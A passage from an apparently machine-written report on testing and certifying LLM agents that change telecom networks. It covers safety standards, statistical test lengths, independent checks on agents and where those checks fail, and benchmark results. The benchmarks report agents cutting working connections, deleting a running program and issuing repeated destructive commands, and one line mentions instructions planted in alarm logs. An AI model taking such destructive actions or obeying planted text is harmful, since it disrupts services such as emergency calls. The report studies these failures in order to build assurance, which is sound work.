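| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can decide automatically | The LLM decides which changes to block |
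| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot decide automatically | The LLM looks for signs that the check is faulty |
| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | The LLM writes the code of the check |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | The LLM writes the code of a diagnostic screen |
| C | Sits outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The LLM proposes reroutes, and the check has to stop the bad ones |
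| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because of strict separation | The LLM summarises old trouble tickets on an isolated computer |

The congested-link agent would be at Level C if an independent check stood between it and the network, and at Level A1 if the operator relied on the agent's own judgement to protect emergency calls. Existing standards are enough for any class of AI at Level D, but TR 5469 has no method for Class III at any other level, including C. Adding an independent check therefore reduces the danger, but the operator still has to argue that the agent belongs in Class II.

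Operators would still want the check because it can make dangerous changes much rarer. If the agent proposes ten changes an hour and one in a thousand is dangerous, it makes one dangerous proposal every 100 hours. A check that misses fewer than one in a thousand of those would let a dangerous change through less than once in 100,000 hours, which is within the range for SIL 1. The agent alone would still be far too unreliable to meet that level. This calculation assumes that the check's misses are unrelated to the agent's errors. If both use the same outdated map of the network, the check can miss a mistake the agent made because of that map.

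IEC 61508 lets owners use an ordinary control system, not built to a safety standard, if other equipment supplies the protection. Under the 2010 edition, the owner may not assume that the control system's dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and needs data to support the rate it assumes. An operator could treat its agent the same way, but it would still have to measure how often the agent makes dangerous proposals, because that rate determines how good the check must be.

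TR 5469 also considers a human supervisor, perhaps aided by a simulator that predicts the effects of each decision. It warns that a supervisor can add risk as well as reduce it. In its example, a self-driving car slows down because of black ice, and the driver, who cannot see the ice, takes over because the car seems too cautious. A network engineer who overrides a check that seems too strict could make the same mistake.

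A safety function is meant to lead to a safe state, but in telecommunications, a check that blocks a reroute leaves the network as it was. That is safe if the network was working, but if the link was already dropping emergency calls, blocking the reroute prolongs the harm. The check can therefore fail dangerously by letting a bad change through or by stopping a necessary one, and a failure target would have to cover both.

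### The standards in preparation

TR 5469 describes problems and possible methods but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO and IEC are writing a successor that sets requirements, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the general functional safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 3 will give examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3 at the committee-draft stage, with the comment period closing on 11 April 2026.

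The third edition of IEC 61508 will rely on this specification. The 2025 draft covers Class I software directly and Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software but allows SILs for the hardware that runs such software. Voting on the software part, IEC's *Functional safety*, Part 3 (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, an industry group, lists early 2027 as the new edition's expected publication date.

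The new edition could make it easier to certify the equipment around an agent. Its software part adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken, and gives separate guidance on data-driven systems. Certifying the agent itself depends largely on whether assessors will accept an LLM as Class II. A supplier could argue that a narrow task, a few tools and a strong independent check make the remaining risk manageable. An assessor could reply that these measures limit the consequences of a bad answer without making the model's answers more predictable. The classes are based on whether suitable methods exist, so the outcome will probably depend on test evidence.

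Railways are more cautious. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the railway software standard focuses on AI in software that is not safety-critical and in development work, such as organising requirements and prioritising tests. These uses would correspond roughly to Usage Levels B and D.

In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write separate standards for the AI Act, covering ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Only the quality-management standard had appeared by October 2026. A provider that follows an officially listed standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, so the missing standards on accuracy and robustness matter most to someone testing an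 agent.

Even once published, the standards are unlikely to say how many dangerous reroutes are acceptable, because they also have to cover recruitment software, exam marking and power grids, whose errors have little in common. They can require a provider to choose suitable measures and justify its thresholds, but a limit on dangerous reroutes in telephone networks would have to come from the telecoms sector.

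### The allied agencies' guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means only functional safety. The agencies leave room for an LLM to plan maintenance or advise an operator, but not to decide whether a boiler should shut down. Models have improved considerably in the year since, but better general performance does not show how often a model would get that decision wrong in a particular plant.

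For AI that does enter a plant, the agencies recommend testing in this order:

1. The operator starts on infrastructure built for testing. Rough simulations are acceptable early on because they allow many quick repetitions.
2. As the system matures, the operator moves to more realistic equipment outside production, including hardware in the loop, which connects real controllers to a simulated process.
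3. Only after sufficient testing there does the operator move the AI into production, where testing continues.

The agencies do not define "sufficient". They also advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, for instance when the AI's output quality falls too low. They leave the values to the operator, which is reasonable for guidance that covers both dams and traffic lights. But a threshold helps only if the operator can measure output quality while the system is running. An operator will notice a failed forecast of water pressure within hours but may not notice a filled standby route for months.

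Their fictional example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, shows how easily a safety requirement can end up without a figure. The company sets measurable targets for the system's benefits, including 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. It also sets three safety and security requirements. The first is to protect the data it collects and log access to them, and the second is to use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth to collect them. The third is that false alarms be "rare" and give operators enough context to act on. Because no figure defines "rare", an assessor would have to guess whether the system had met this requirement.

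The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office-type information technology, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. They list three security documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as examples of leading AI standards.

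### What telecommunications bodies specify

Telecommunications operators rarely assign SILs to their networks. They usually work to availability targets, such as 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Five minutes without emergency calls counts the same as five minutes without video unless availability is calculated separately for each service.

ETSI's baseline for AI, TS 104 223, includes requirements for protecting a model and its data, controlling access and testing security before release. These requirements are useful for an agent with write access. An attacker who can plant text in an alarm log might use it to give the agent instructions, and a security test should try that. A safety test would instead give the agent genuine alarms, with no attacker present, and look for dangerous changes. An operator needs both tests because an agent could pass either one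 and fail the other. For example, it could resist every planted instruction and still make a dangerous change, such as filling a standby route.

3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks, comes closer to testing what a model does. Its TS 28.105 lets an operator's management system request a test of a machine-learning model on data that the developers did not use for training, and receive a score on a stated measure. 3GPP standardises the request and the report but lets the operator set the required score. The format suits a model that predicts traffic, because each forecast can be compared with the actual traffic. It suits an agent less well, because an agent can reroute traffic in a way that meets its immediate goal but weakens the network, and a score for that goal would not measure the harm.

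The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and suppliers that specifies radio networks with interchangeable parts, requires developers to train and test a model before deploying it in the network. The alliance's certificates and badges show that equipment follows the specified interfaces and works with other suppliers' products. A base station could pass those tests and still carry out a harmful command.

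Recommendation Y.3173 from ITU-T, the United Nations' telecommunications standards arm, provides a method for grading a network's intelligence. Like TM Forum's autonomy levels, the grades reflect how much the system does on its own, not how safely it does it, so a network could reach a higher grade by giving an unreliable agent more tasks.

Standards for agents themselves are at an earlier stage. Ferrag and colleagues describe 3GPP's Release 20 as the study phase for the sixth generation of mobile networks (6G), with binding specifications beginning in Release 21. 3GPP's study report already describes AI agents that interpret goals and make decisions together, and drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, explore how agents might exchange tasks. None of this work yet defines a common architecture for agents. This makes a common test difficult, because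 suppliers may disagree about where the agent ends and the network's own controls begin. ITU is also due to settle performance requirements and evaluation criteria for 6G by 2027, including for AI-native operation, but these will apply to candidate technologies rather than to an individual operator's agent.

None of the telecommunications specifications above states how often an agent with write access may make a dangerous change, and none describes a test that would measure that rate. TR 5469 and the allied agencies' guidance also lack both the limit and the test. IEC 61508 provides numerical limits, but it links them to development methods that cannot be applied to an LLM.

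An operator can still use the part of IEC's method that does not depend on how the software was written. It can name a hazard, such as a region losing emergency calls, set the maximum acceptable frequency for it, and divide that limit among the agent, the check and the engineers who undo bad changes. This would give the operator its own pass mark, although another operator might choose one a hundred times looser. The operator would also have to show by measurement that its agent stays within its share of the limit, because a certificate of good development practice cannot show that.

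## Theory: how much testing a low failure rate takes

An operator that has set a limit on dangerous changes can test its agent many times and count the failures. Suppose it runs n trials and none of them fails. If the agent has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent (the result of one does not affect the chances in another), the chance of a completely clean run is

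(1 − p)ⁿ

A bad agent could pass by luck, but the longer the test, the less likely that is. By convention, engineers rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on an agent's failure rate is about 3/n. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above this limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. It is not the probability that an agent that passed is within the limit, because if nearly all the agents that suppliers submitted were above it, most of those that passed could be too.

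### From a limit to a test length

If the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, the operator needs about three million hours without a failure, or some 340 years. If the operator instead sets a limit of one harmful change in 100,000, it needs 300,000 changes without a harmful one. That would take about four years for an agent that makes 200 changes a day.

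| Limit on harmful changes | Clean changes needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 41 years |

These are the shortest tests that can support each limit, and a good agent may still fail them. An agent that makes one harmful change in a million is ten times better than the 1-in-100,000 limit, but it has a 26% chance of making at least one harmful change during the test. If the operator wants to allow for one failure, it needs about 474,000 changes instead of 300,000, and it has to decide this before the test starts. If it plans on 300,000 and extends the test only after a failure, a borderline agent gets two chances, and the risk of accepting it rises from 5% to almost 8%.

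Repairing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove faults that would rarely have caused one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

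*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. By the rule above, demonstrating even the loosest SIL 4 limit would take 34,000 years of failure-free operation.

### Running copies and simulations

Testing many copies at once saves time, but it can still take too long when the allowed failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for NASA flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

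Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that handle few inputs in service but can run each one quickly in testing, because a short test can then cover years of service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing to reach the same target, and one that handles one a day would need 16 months. The exception did not help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. They also warned that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to run each one.

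A network agent is a slow system in this sense. If it needs two minutes to work through a simulated fault, one copy would finish 300,000 faults in about 14 months, and 100 copies would take just over four days. So an operator with a good simulator can easily run enough trials to support a limit of one harmful change in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper: cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and the doubt is now about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each answer was right.

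That second doubt is serious for an agent that can fill a standby route unnoticed. If the scoring method misses half of all harmful changes, 300,000 changes with no detected harm support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 50,000. If it never detects filled standby routes, the test supports no limit on the rate of that error.

The records also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether to override a self-driving car. A log may list four failures without showing whether each was needless braking or a failure to brake. They found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Some failures are hard to recognise, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that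 the car needed to brake. An operator has the same difficulty with a check that blocks a reroute, since nobody sees what the reroute would have done.

The simulated faults must also resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. Suppose one real fault in a hundred happens during a storm, and the simulator contains no storms. An agent that mishandled every storm fault would make a harmful change in 1% of real cases and still pass the test perfectly.

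### Why copies fail together

Copies of an agent share the same model, instructions and map of the network, so if one copy misreads a set of alarms, the others probably will too. Random variation in the model's output makes the copies differ a little, so repeating a fault shows how consistently the agent handles it, but almost nothing about how it handles other faults. In the extreme case, the agent always treats a given fault the same way. If the operator then tests 3,000 different faults 100 times each, the 300,000 trials count as only 3,000, and they support a limit of one in 1,000 rather than one in 100,000.

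The telephone network is an example. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell system's switches as complex products that reportedly met a target of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T's switches ran the same software, and a flaw in it spread the failure from one switch to the next for about nine hours. Nobody could have predicted this by adding up the years each switch had run reliably on its own.

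Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons: difficult inputs tend to arrive one after another, a first failure can corrupt the software's memory, and conditions can get steadily worse. All three could happen to an agent during a storm, when links keep failing and its own earlier mistakes are part of the record it works from. Salako and Zhao also found cases in which a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. A few isolated failures suggest that the trials were independent, whereas a long run without any may be a single lucky stretch in which each trial depended on the one before.

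Using different models probably wouldn't make their failures independent, since even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and their failures coincided far more often than independent failures would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. Language models share much of their training data, which probably makes the overlap worse.

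The same overlap can undermine a separate check. If the agent and the check each err once in a thousand times, the operator can multiply the two rates to get one in a million only after measuring the check's miss rate on mistakes the agent actually makes. Showing that this rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dangerous proposals without a miss, and the agent would have to make three million proposals to produce that many. Testing the agent and check together against a limit of one in a million would also take three million proposals. Engineers can save time by writing dangerous proposals by hand, but the result then depends on how well they have imagined the agent's mistakes.

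### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The calculation so far leaves out what the operator knew before the test. Bayesian statistics includes it by starting with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updating that belief as results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini show that, with no useful earlier knowledge, the chance of getting through another period as long as the failure-free one already observed is 50:50. After one year without failures, an agent would have an even chance of getting through the next year without one, and a one-in-eleven chance of getting through the next ten.

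A strong prior belief that an agent is safe changes how much testing is needed, but someone has to justify that belief. A supplier might point to eight earlier agents that all turned out to be safe. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that the next one is safe is then (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, assuming that it closely resembles the old ones and that nothing else is known.

An assessor can rarely say how likely every possible failure rate is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a method that needs only a partial belief, such as "90% confident that the rate is below this goal". The assessor then considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing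 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is no worse than a goal ε, and p is the limit the assessor needs to support, the confidence after n clean trials is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

By the classical calculation, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are enough if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but that it takes 476 million if the assessor starts out only 10% confident.

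The same formula works for network changes. The table uses a limit of one harmful change in 100,000 and a goal a hundred times stricter, one in ten million.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean changes needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75,000 | 1 year |
| 50% | 297,000 | 4 years |
| 10% | 519,000 | 7 years |

Earlier evidence can therefore save three years of testing, but only if the assessor is already 90% sure of something much stronger than the claim under test. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means. A network operator could make a similar argument about a check written in ordinary code, but hardly about the language model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that strong prior confidence could make the necessary testing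 feasible. It describes better prospects for systems whose tests developers can automate than for cars.

Under this method, a failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing required. For a stricter limit of about four deaths per billion miles, the 90% assessor needs roughly 186 million miles without a death. After a single death, the requirement rises to 3.9 billion miles. A car as safe as the assessor believed would almost never have had that accident, so the accident undermines the belief that had shortened the test.

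New versions also need more testing than a supplier might expect. Once the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles, a new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is at least as safe. If the assessor is 99% certain, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The 80% figure is higher than the old version's 69 million because the assessor had a stronger belief about the old version than about how the two versions compare. A supplier's assurance that its new model is "probably no worse" would therefore save an operator very little testing.

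Operators can also reduce how much depends on the agent. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection had to provide any further reliability the system needed. A telephone network operator could likewise keep a route for emergency calls that the agent has no permission to change.

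### Dividing the problem into layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose dividing an agent's safety into parts that different people can test with different methods. Their example is a robot in a care home. The last column of the table applies their layers to the congested link.

| Layer | What it examines | Care robot | Network agent |
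|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The plan, against the request and the rules | Rejects a visit during rest hours | Rejects a plan that touches emergency-call functions without permission |
| Operating conditions | The current situation, against the operational design domain | Blocks a room where a medical procedure is under way | Blocks a reroute while engineers are repairing the second route |
| Physical execution | The action as it happens | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor | Undoes the reroute if calls start to drop |

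Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. The intent layer's assumption is that an authorised person made the request, and its guarantee is that the plan follows the rules. That guarantee is the operating-conditions layer's assumption, and the operating-conditions layer's guarantee is the execution layer's assumption. If execution runs into trouble, a signal goes back up the layers and the agent makes a new plan.

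A plan is safe only if all three guarantees hold. By the chain rule of probability,

P(safe) = P(intent) × P(conditions, given intent) × P(execution, given both)

If each factor is 99.9%, the product is about 99.7%. An assessor who knows only how often each layer succeeds on its own can use the Bonferroni bound, which rests on the fact that the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

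P(safe) ≥ P(intent) + P(conditions) + P(execution) − 2

This also gives 99.7%, so up to about three plans in a thousand could be unsafe. At that rate, an agent that carried out 200 plans a day would produce about four unsafe ones a week. To keep the total failure rate below one in 100,000 plans, each layer could fail only about once in 300,000.

The layers examine different things, so a strong one cannot make up for a weak one. With an agent and a backup check, by contrast, harm occurs only if both fail. The difference matters when the same language model runs several parts. If the three layers always failed on the same plans, only one plan in a thousand would be unsafe instead of three, whereas a backup check that always failed together with its agent would prevent no harm.

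Dividing a system into layers does not by itself reduce the testing required. Showing that one layer fails less than once in 300,000 plans takes 900,000 trials without a failure, or about 1.2 million per layer to have 95% confidence that all three layers meet their limits. Testing the complete system against the overall limit takes only 300,000. Dividing the system helps when a layer can be tested cheaply without a network, or when engineers can verify it without trials, as they might for an execution layer written in ordinary code.

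Bensalem and colleagues also offer what they describe as a tighter lower bound, but it is actually an upper bound, so an assessor should not use it. The formula adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together, to avoid counting those cases twice. But it subtracts the chance that all three layers fail three times and adds it back three times, so that chance is never deducted from the total. In the paper's example, the formula gives 83.0%, while the exact calculation gives 82.6%. The simple Bonferroni bound gives 77%, which is low but safe to rely on.

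### Whether three layers are the minimum

The title makes the strong claim that safe deployment requires this structure. The argument is based on when information becomes available. A rule-checker can examine the plan before anyone observes the operating conditions, but confirming those conditions requires observing them, and safe execution can't be confirmed until the action is under way. According to Bensalem and colleagues, a design with fewer than three stages must either judge something before the facts exist or carry out three stages inside a single component.

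The proof assumes that the intent check uses only information from before any observation of the world. This may suit a robot that has to move around to see, but a network agent reads the alarms and traffic figures before it has a plan, and reading them doesn't change the network. One check could compare the finished plan with both the rules and the current state of the network just before execution, and a second could monitor the result. Some rules, such as a ban on changes that would leave a standby route too full, can only be checked using both the plan and the network's current state.

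Bensalem and colleagues would probably count the combined check as two layers, but counting every working two-stage design as three stages would make their claim true largely by definition. Their better argument for keeping the stages visible is that an outside examiner can test each one separately and see which failed. They are also right to argue against relying on a single early check, since software that sees only the text of a plan cannot know how full a link is.

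### Problems the paper leaves open

Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the probabilities in these formulas for an LLM agent. An agent's steps are not independent trials, because each step depends on the ones before it. Bensalem and colleagues review several statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, but none also handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layers and a shared model. The uncertainties in the three estimates also add up. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

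Conditions also change after testing. The network may grow beyond its operational design domain, or the model may start to produce kinds of plans that nobody tested. Under an ordinary contract, the guarantee lapses entirely when the assumption about conditions fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion to how far conditions depart from the assumption. That requires a measure of the distance between two plans, and none exists for plans written by a language model. Comparing their text wouldn't be enough, because two router commands that differ by a single digit can send traffic to opposite ends of the country.

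The framework covers only one agent at a time. When several agents work together, one can mislead another through a series of messages that are each true and harmless. The intent layer compares a plan with a person's request and does not examine what other agents have said. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further layer that traces every instruction back to an authorised person. It would catch an unauthorised instruction, but not a planning agent passing on an honest mistake about which route was free.

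## Controlled experiments: benchmarks and red-team tests

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In a red-team test, people deliberately try to make a system fail. Either kind of test can expose an agent's mistakes before they affect customers, and an automated benchmark can also run the thousands of trials needed to show that the failure rate is below a low limit. But a trial with no recorded failure is evidence of safety only if the scoring would have detected any harm the agent caused.

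The scores also go out of date quickly. The strongest models in the experiments below are GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. Some experiments used models from 2024. Today's models would probably do better on most of these tasks. The test designs and the kinds of mistakes they exposed are likely to stay useful longer.

### Scoring every step of a repair

Experts usually write network benchmarks by hand, which can take months and often produces fewer than 300 tasks. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate the tasks instead. For a repair task, the program starts with a healthy network in an emulator, which runs real networking software on virtual devices. The program then introduces a hidden fault, which the agent has to find and fix one command at a time.

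In one example, a router connects six computers, each on its own part of the network. The agent starts with the results of a test in which every device tries to reach every other, and only 10 of the 42 attempts succeed. Five computers can reach the router, but no computer can reach another, which suggests that the router has stopped forwarding traffic between them. The sixth computer seems to have a separate problem. The agent can check the router's settings and turn forwarding back on. Its instructions include a warning not to break working connections.

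Zhou and colleagues score the result separately from the steps that led to it. An agent gets 1 for correctness if the final state of the network matches the target, and 0 otherwise. For a repair, this means the connections work again, whichever commands restored them. The agent gets 1 for safety only if the network satisfies the task's constraints after every command. An agent that cuts a working connection with its third command and restores it with its fourth can therefore get 1 for correctness and 0 for safety.

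Longer repairs make a high safety score harder to achieve. If each command is safe 99% of the time, independently of the others, a repair of 19 commands is safe throughout only 83% of the time. An agent can also avoid causing damage by changing nothing, so a high safety score means little without a reasonable correctness score. Zhou and colleagues found that agents using GPT-4o often applied unsafe fixes, while others failed to act even when a safe fix existed.

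Researchers tested five agents that used GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. The tasks involved planning capacity in a data centre, repairing routes, and correcting the rules on which parts of an online shop's software may communicate. The agents got 24% of tasks right on average, and the best scored below 60%. Some of their mistakes would have caused outages in a live system. In one case an agent assigned the wrong addresses and cut working connections, and in another an agent deleted a running program.

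The number of tasks also affected whether one agent looked safer than another. On 150 of the online-shop tasks, a GPT-4o agent and a Qwen agent had similar safety scores, but on 2,000 tasks the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe. When an agent succeeds about half the time, the margin of error is eight percentage points either way with 150 tasks and about two with 2,000.

The routing tasks could not detect an agent that uses up the capacity of a standby route. The emulated network has only one router, so there is no second route, and a test of whether devices can reach each other would not detect a link that is nearly full. The tasks could require spare capacity, since the data-centre tasks already check for minimum bandwidth.

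### When an agent makes things worse

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) models a network as a finite state machine, a list of possible states and the rules for moving between them. Commands that only read data leave the state unchanged, but a command that changes a setting puts the network into a pending state while the routers exchange information and work out new routes. The network then settles into a new stable state or, if something fails or takes too long, an error state. When the agent stops, a program checks the final state for required properties, such as that one device can reach another.

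In this model, the same commands always lead to the same score, so any variation between runs must come from the agent. Twabi and colleagues prove this by assuming that each command has one possible result in a given state. Real routing software may not always satisfy that assumption, but a certifier needs a test that another assessor can repeat.

If an agent succeeds, the researchers run its commands a second time and check that the network still works. Operators often reapply settings automatically, and commands that are harmless on a new router can disrupt one in service. In the researchers' example, the second run briefly stops a router from sending hello messages to its neighbours, which may then drop their connections to it. But the score depends only on the network's state after it has settled again, so an interruption that ends before then would not lower the score, even if callers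 had lost their connections.

The five tasks range from basic routing among four routers to a company network with two internet providers. Each run had a limit of 100 turns and 30 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in 18 of 75 runs, or 24%. It completed the basic task 60% of the time and the other four only 15% of the time. Qwen3-Coder-30b succeeded in 12% of runs, Llama 3.3 in 7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next in 5%. (The paper describes 25 repetitions of each task, but 75 runs across five tasks would be 15.)

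Twabi and colleagues also counted "meltdowns", such as repeating a command four times in a row or issuing three destructive commands out of five. GPT-5 had the highest success rate but also the highest meltdown rate, at 39%, because it made longer and more ambitious attempts. Llama 3.3 had the lowest meltdown rate, at 21%, largely because it usually stopped after three or four turns.

An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of danger. Suppose one agent fails at 10% of its tasks, but always by stopping and calling an engineer. A second agent fails at 2%, but half of those failures cut off a region. The second agent has the better average, yet no operator should give it write access without a check that blocks such commands. A certifier would want failures sorted by their effect on the network, with a separate limit for the worst kind.

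### Finding the fault

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduces NIKA, a benchmark that tests only diagnosis. Its 640 incidents combine 54 kinds of fault with five kinds of network. The agent has more than 30 measuring tools and must say whether anything is wrong, locate the fault and identify its cause. Wang and colleagues ran three models from 2025 on a set of 150 incidents, twice each.

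| Model | Noticed a fault | Located it | Identified the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19% | 6% | 6% |

High scores in the first column of results are weak evidence of skill, because every incident contains a real fault and a program that always answered "something is wrong" would score 100%.

GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of resource-contention faults, which include sudden bursts of traffic on a link. It tended to give vague explanations such as "transient congestion" when the measurements pointed to a deeper cause. This suggests that the congested-link agent may perform poorly, because its alarms come from this kind of problem. Faults also became harder to locate and explain as the networks grew from about 11 devices to about 100, and a national operator has many thousands.

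Wang and colleagues published more than 900 records of the agents' reasoning and tool use. An assessor could use such records to tell sound diagnoses from lucky guesses, which an agent might not repeat.

NIKA does not test repairs. Wang and colleagues explain that this would require judging whether a proposed change is safe to carry out, and they plan to add a tool that checks changes against a model of the network. Even a perfect diagnosis score would not show that an agent's repairs are safe. The agent that filled the standby route, for example, had diagnosed the congestion correctly.

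### Unreliable fault reports

In practice, an engineer often starts from a customer's complaint, which may be wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes both accurate and inaccurate complaints in its 200 scenarios. The complaint accurately describes a real fault in 80 scenarios, names the wrong device in 24, gives the wrong cause in another 24, and describes a fault on a healthy network in the remaining 72.

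The study tested three agents. Claude Code, a general programming agent, and SADE, which adds written procedures for different families of faults, both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, used GPT-5. All three did well when there was a real fault to find. They averaged 0.93 out of 1 when the report was accurate and about the same when it blamed the wrong device or cause, because their own measurements led them to the real fault.

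The agents did worse on healthy networks. They often disproved the reported symptom but kept looking until they found some harmless condition to present as the cause. Tseng and colleagues also rewrote the false reports in different styles. The table compares the standard technical version with a vague one that contains no addresses or device names. It shows false alarms as a percentage of the runs in which the agent gave an answer.

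| Agent | False alarms, standard report | No answer | False alarms, vague report | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 24% | 3% | 34% | 8% |
| Claude Code | 11% | 8% | 74% | 49% |
| ReAct | 16% | 3% | 45% | 8% |

Claude Code was the best of the three on standard reports and the worst on vague ones. It correctly concluded that the network was healthy in only about 13% of its vague-report runs, counting runs without an answer. SADE's extra procedures may have hurt its results on standard reports by giving it more things to suspect. Customers who were confidently wrong caused fewer false alarms than customers who were unsure, because an agent can test a definite claim and reject it.

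*TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models tested on telecoms scenarios in English and Arabic. The models understood the problems reasonably well, but they did not follow the required steps consistently and behaved differently when the same scenario appeared in another form. Operators should therefore test an agent on many versions of each report, including badly written ones.

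A false alarm from an advisory agent wastes an engineer's time, but an agent with write access might act on one and try to repair a working router. *FaulT-Bench* did not test whether agents would do this, because they only had to describe their proposed fix.

*FaulT-Bench* is also the closest thing to a rerun of NIKA with a 2026 model, since it uses three of NIKA's networks and an adapted set of its tools. Its higher scores partly reflect differences between the tests. GPT-5 in a ReAct loop identified the cause of 55% of the faults in NIKA but scored 0.94 on accurate reports in *FaulT-Bench*, where it received a description of the symptoms, faced different faults and was scored differently. A supplier could make the same agent look mediocre or nearly perfect by quoting only one of these figures.

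A full pass of the experiment's 600 runs cost about $165. At that rate, the 300,000 trials needed to support a limit of one harmful change in 100,000 would cost roughly $80,000. An operator could afford that, but repeating the same 200 scenarios would not produce 300,000 independent trials. Creating enough realistic variety is the expensive part, especially for rare faults that engineers have hardly ever seen.

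### When a language model does the marking

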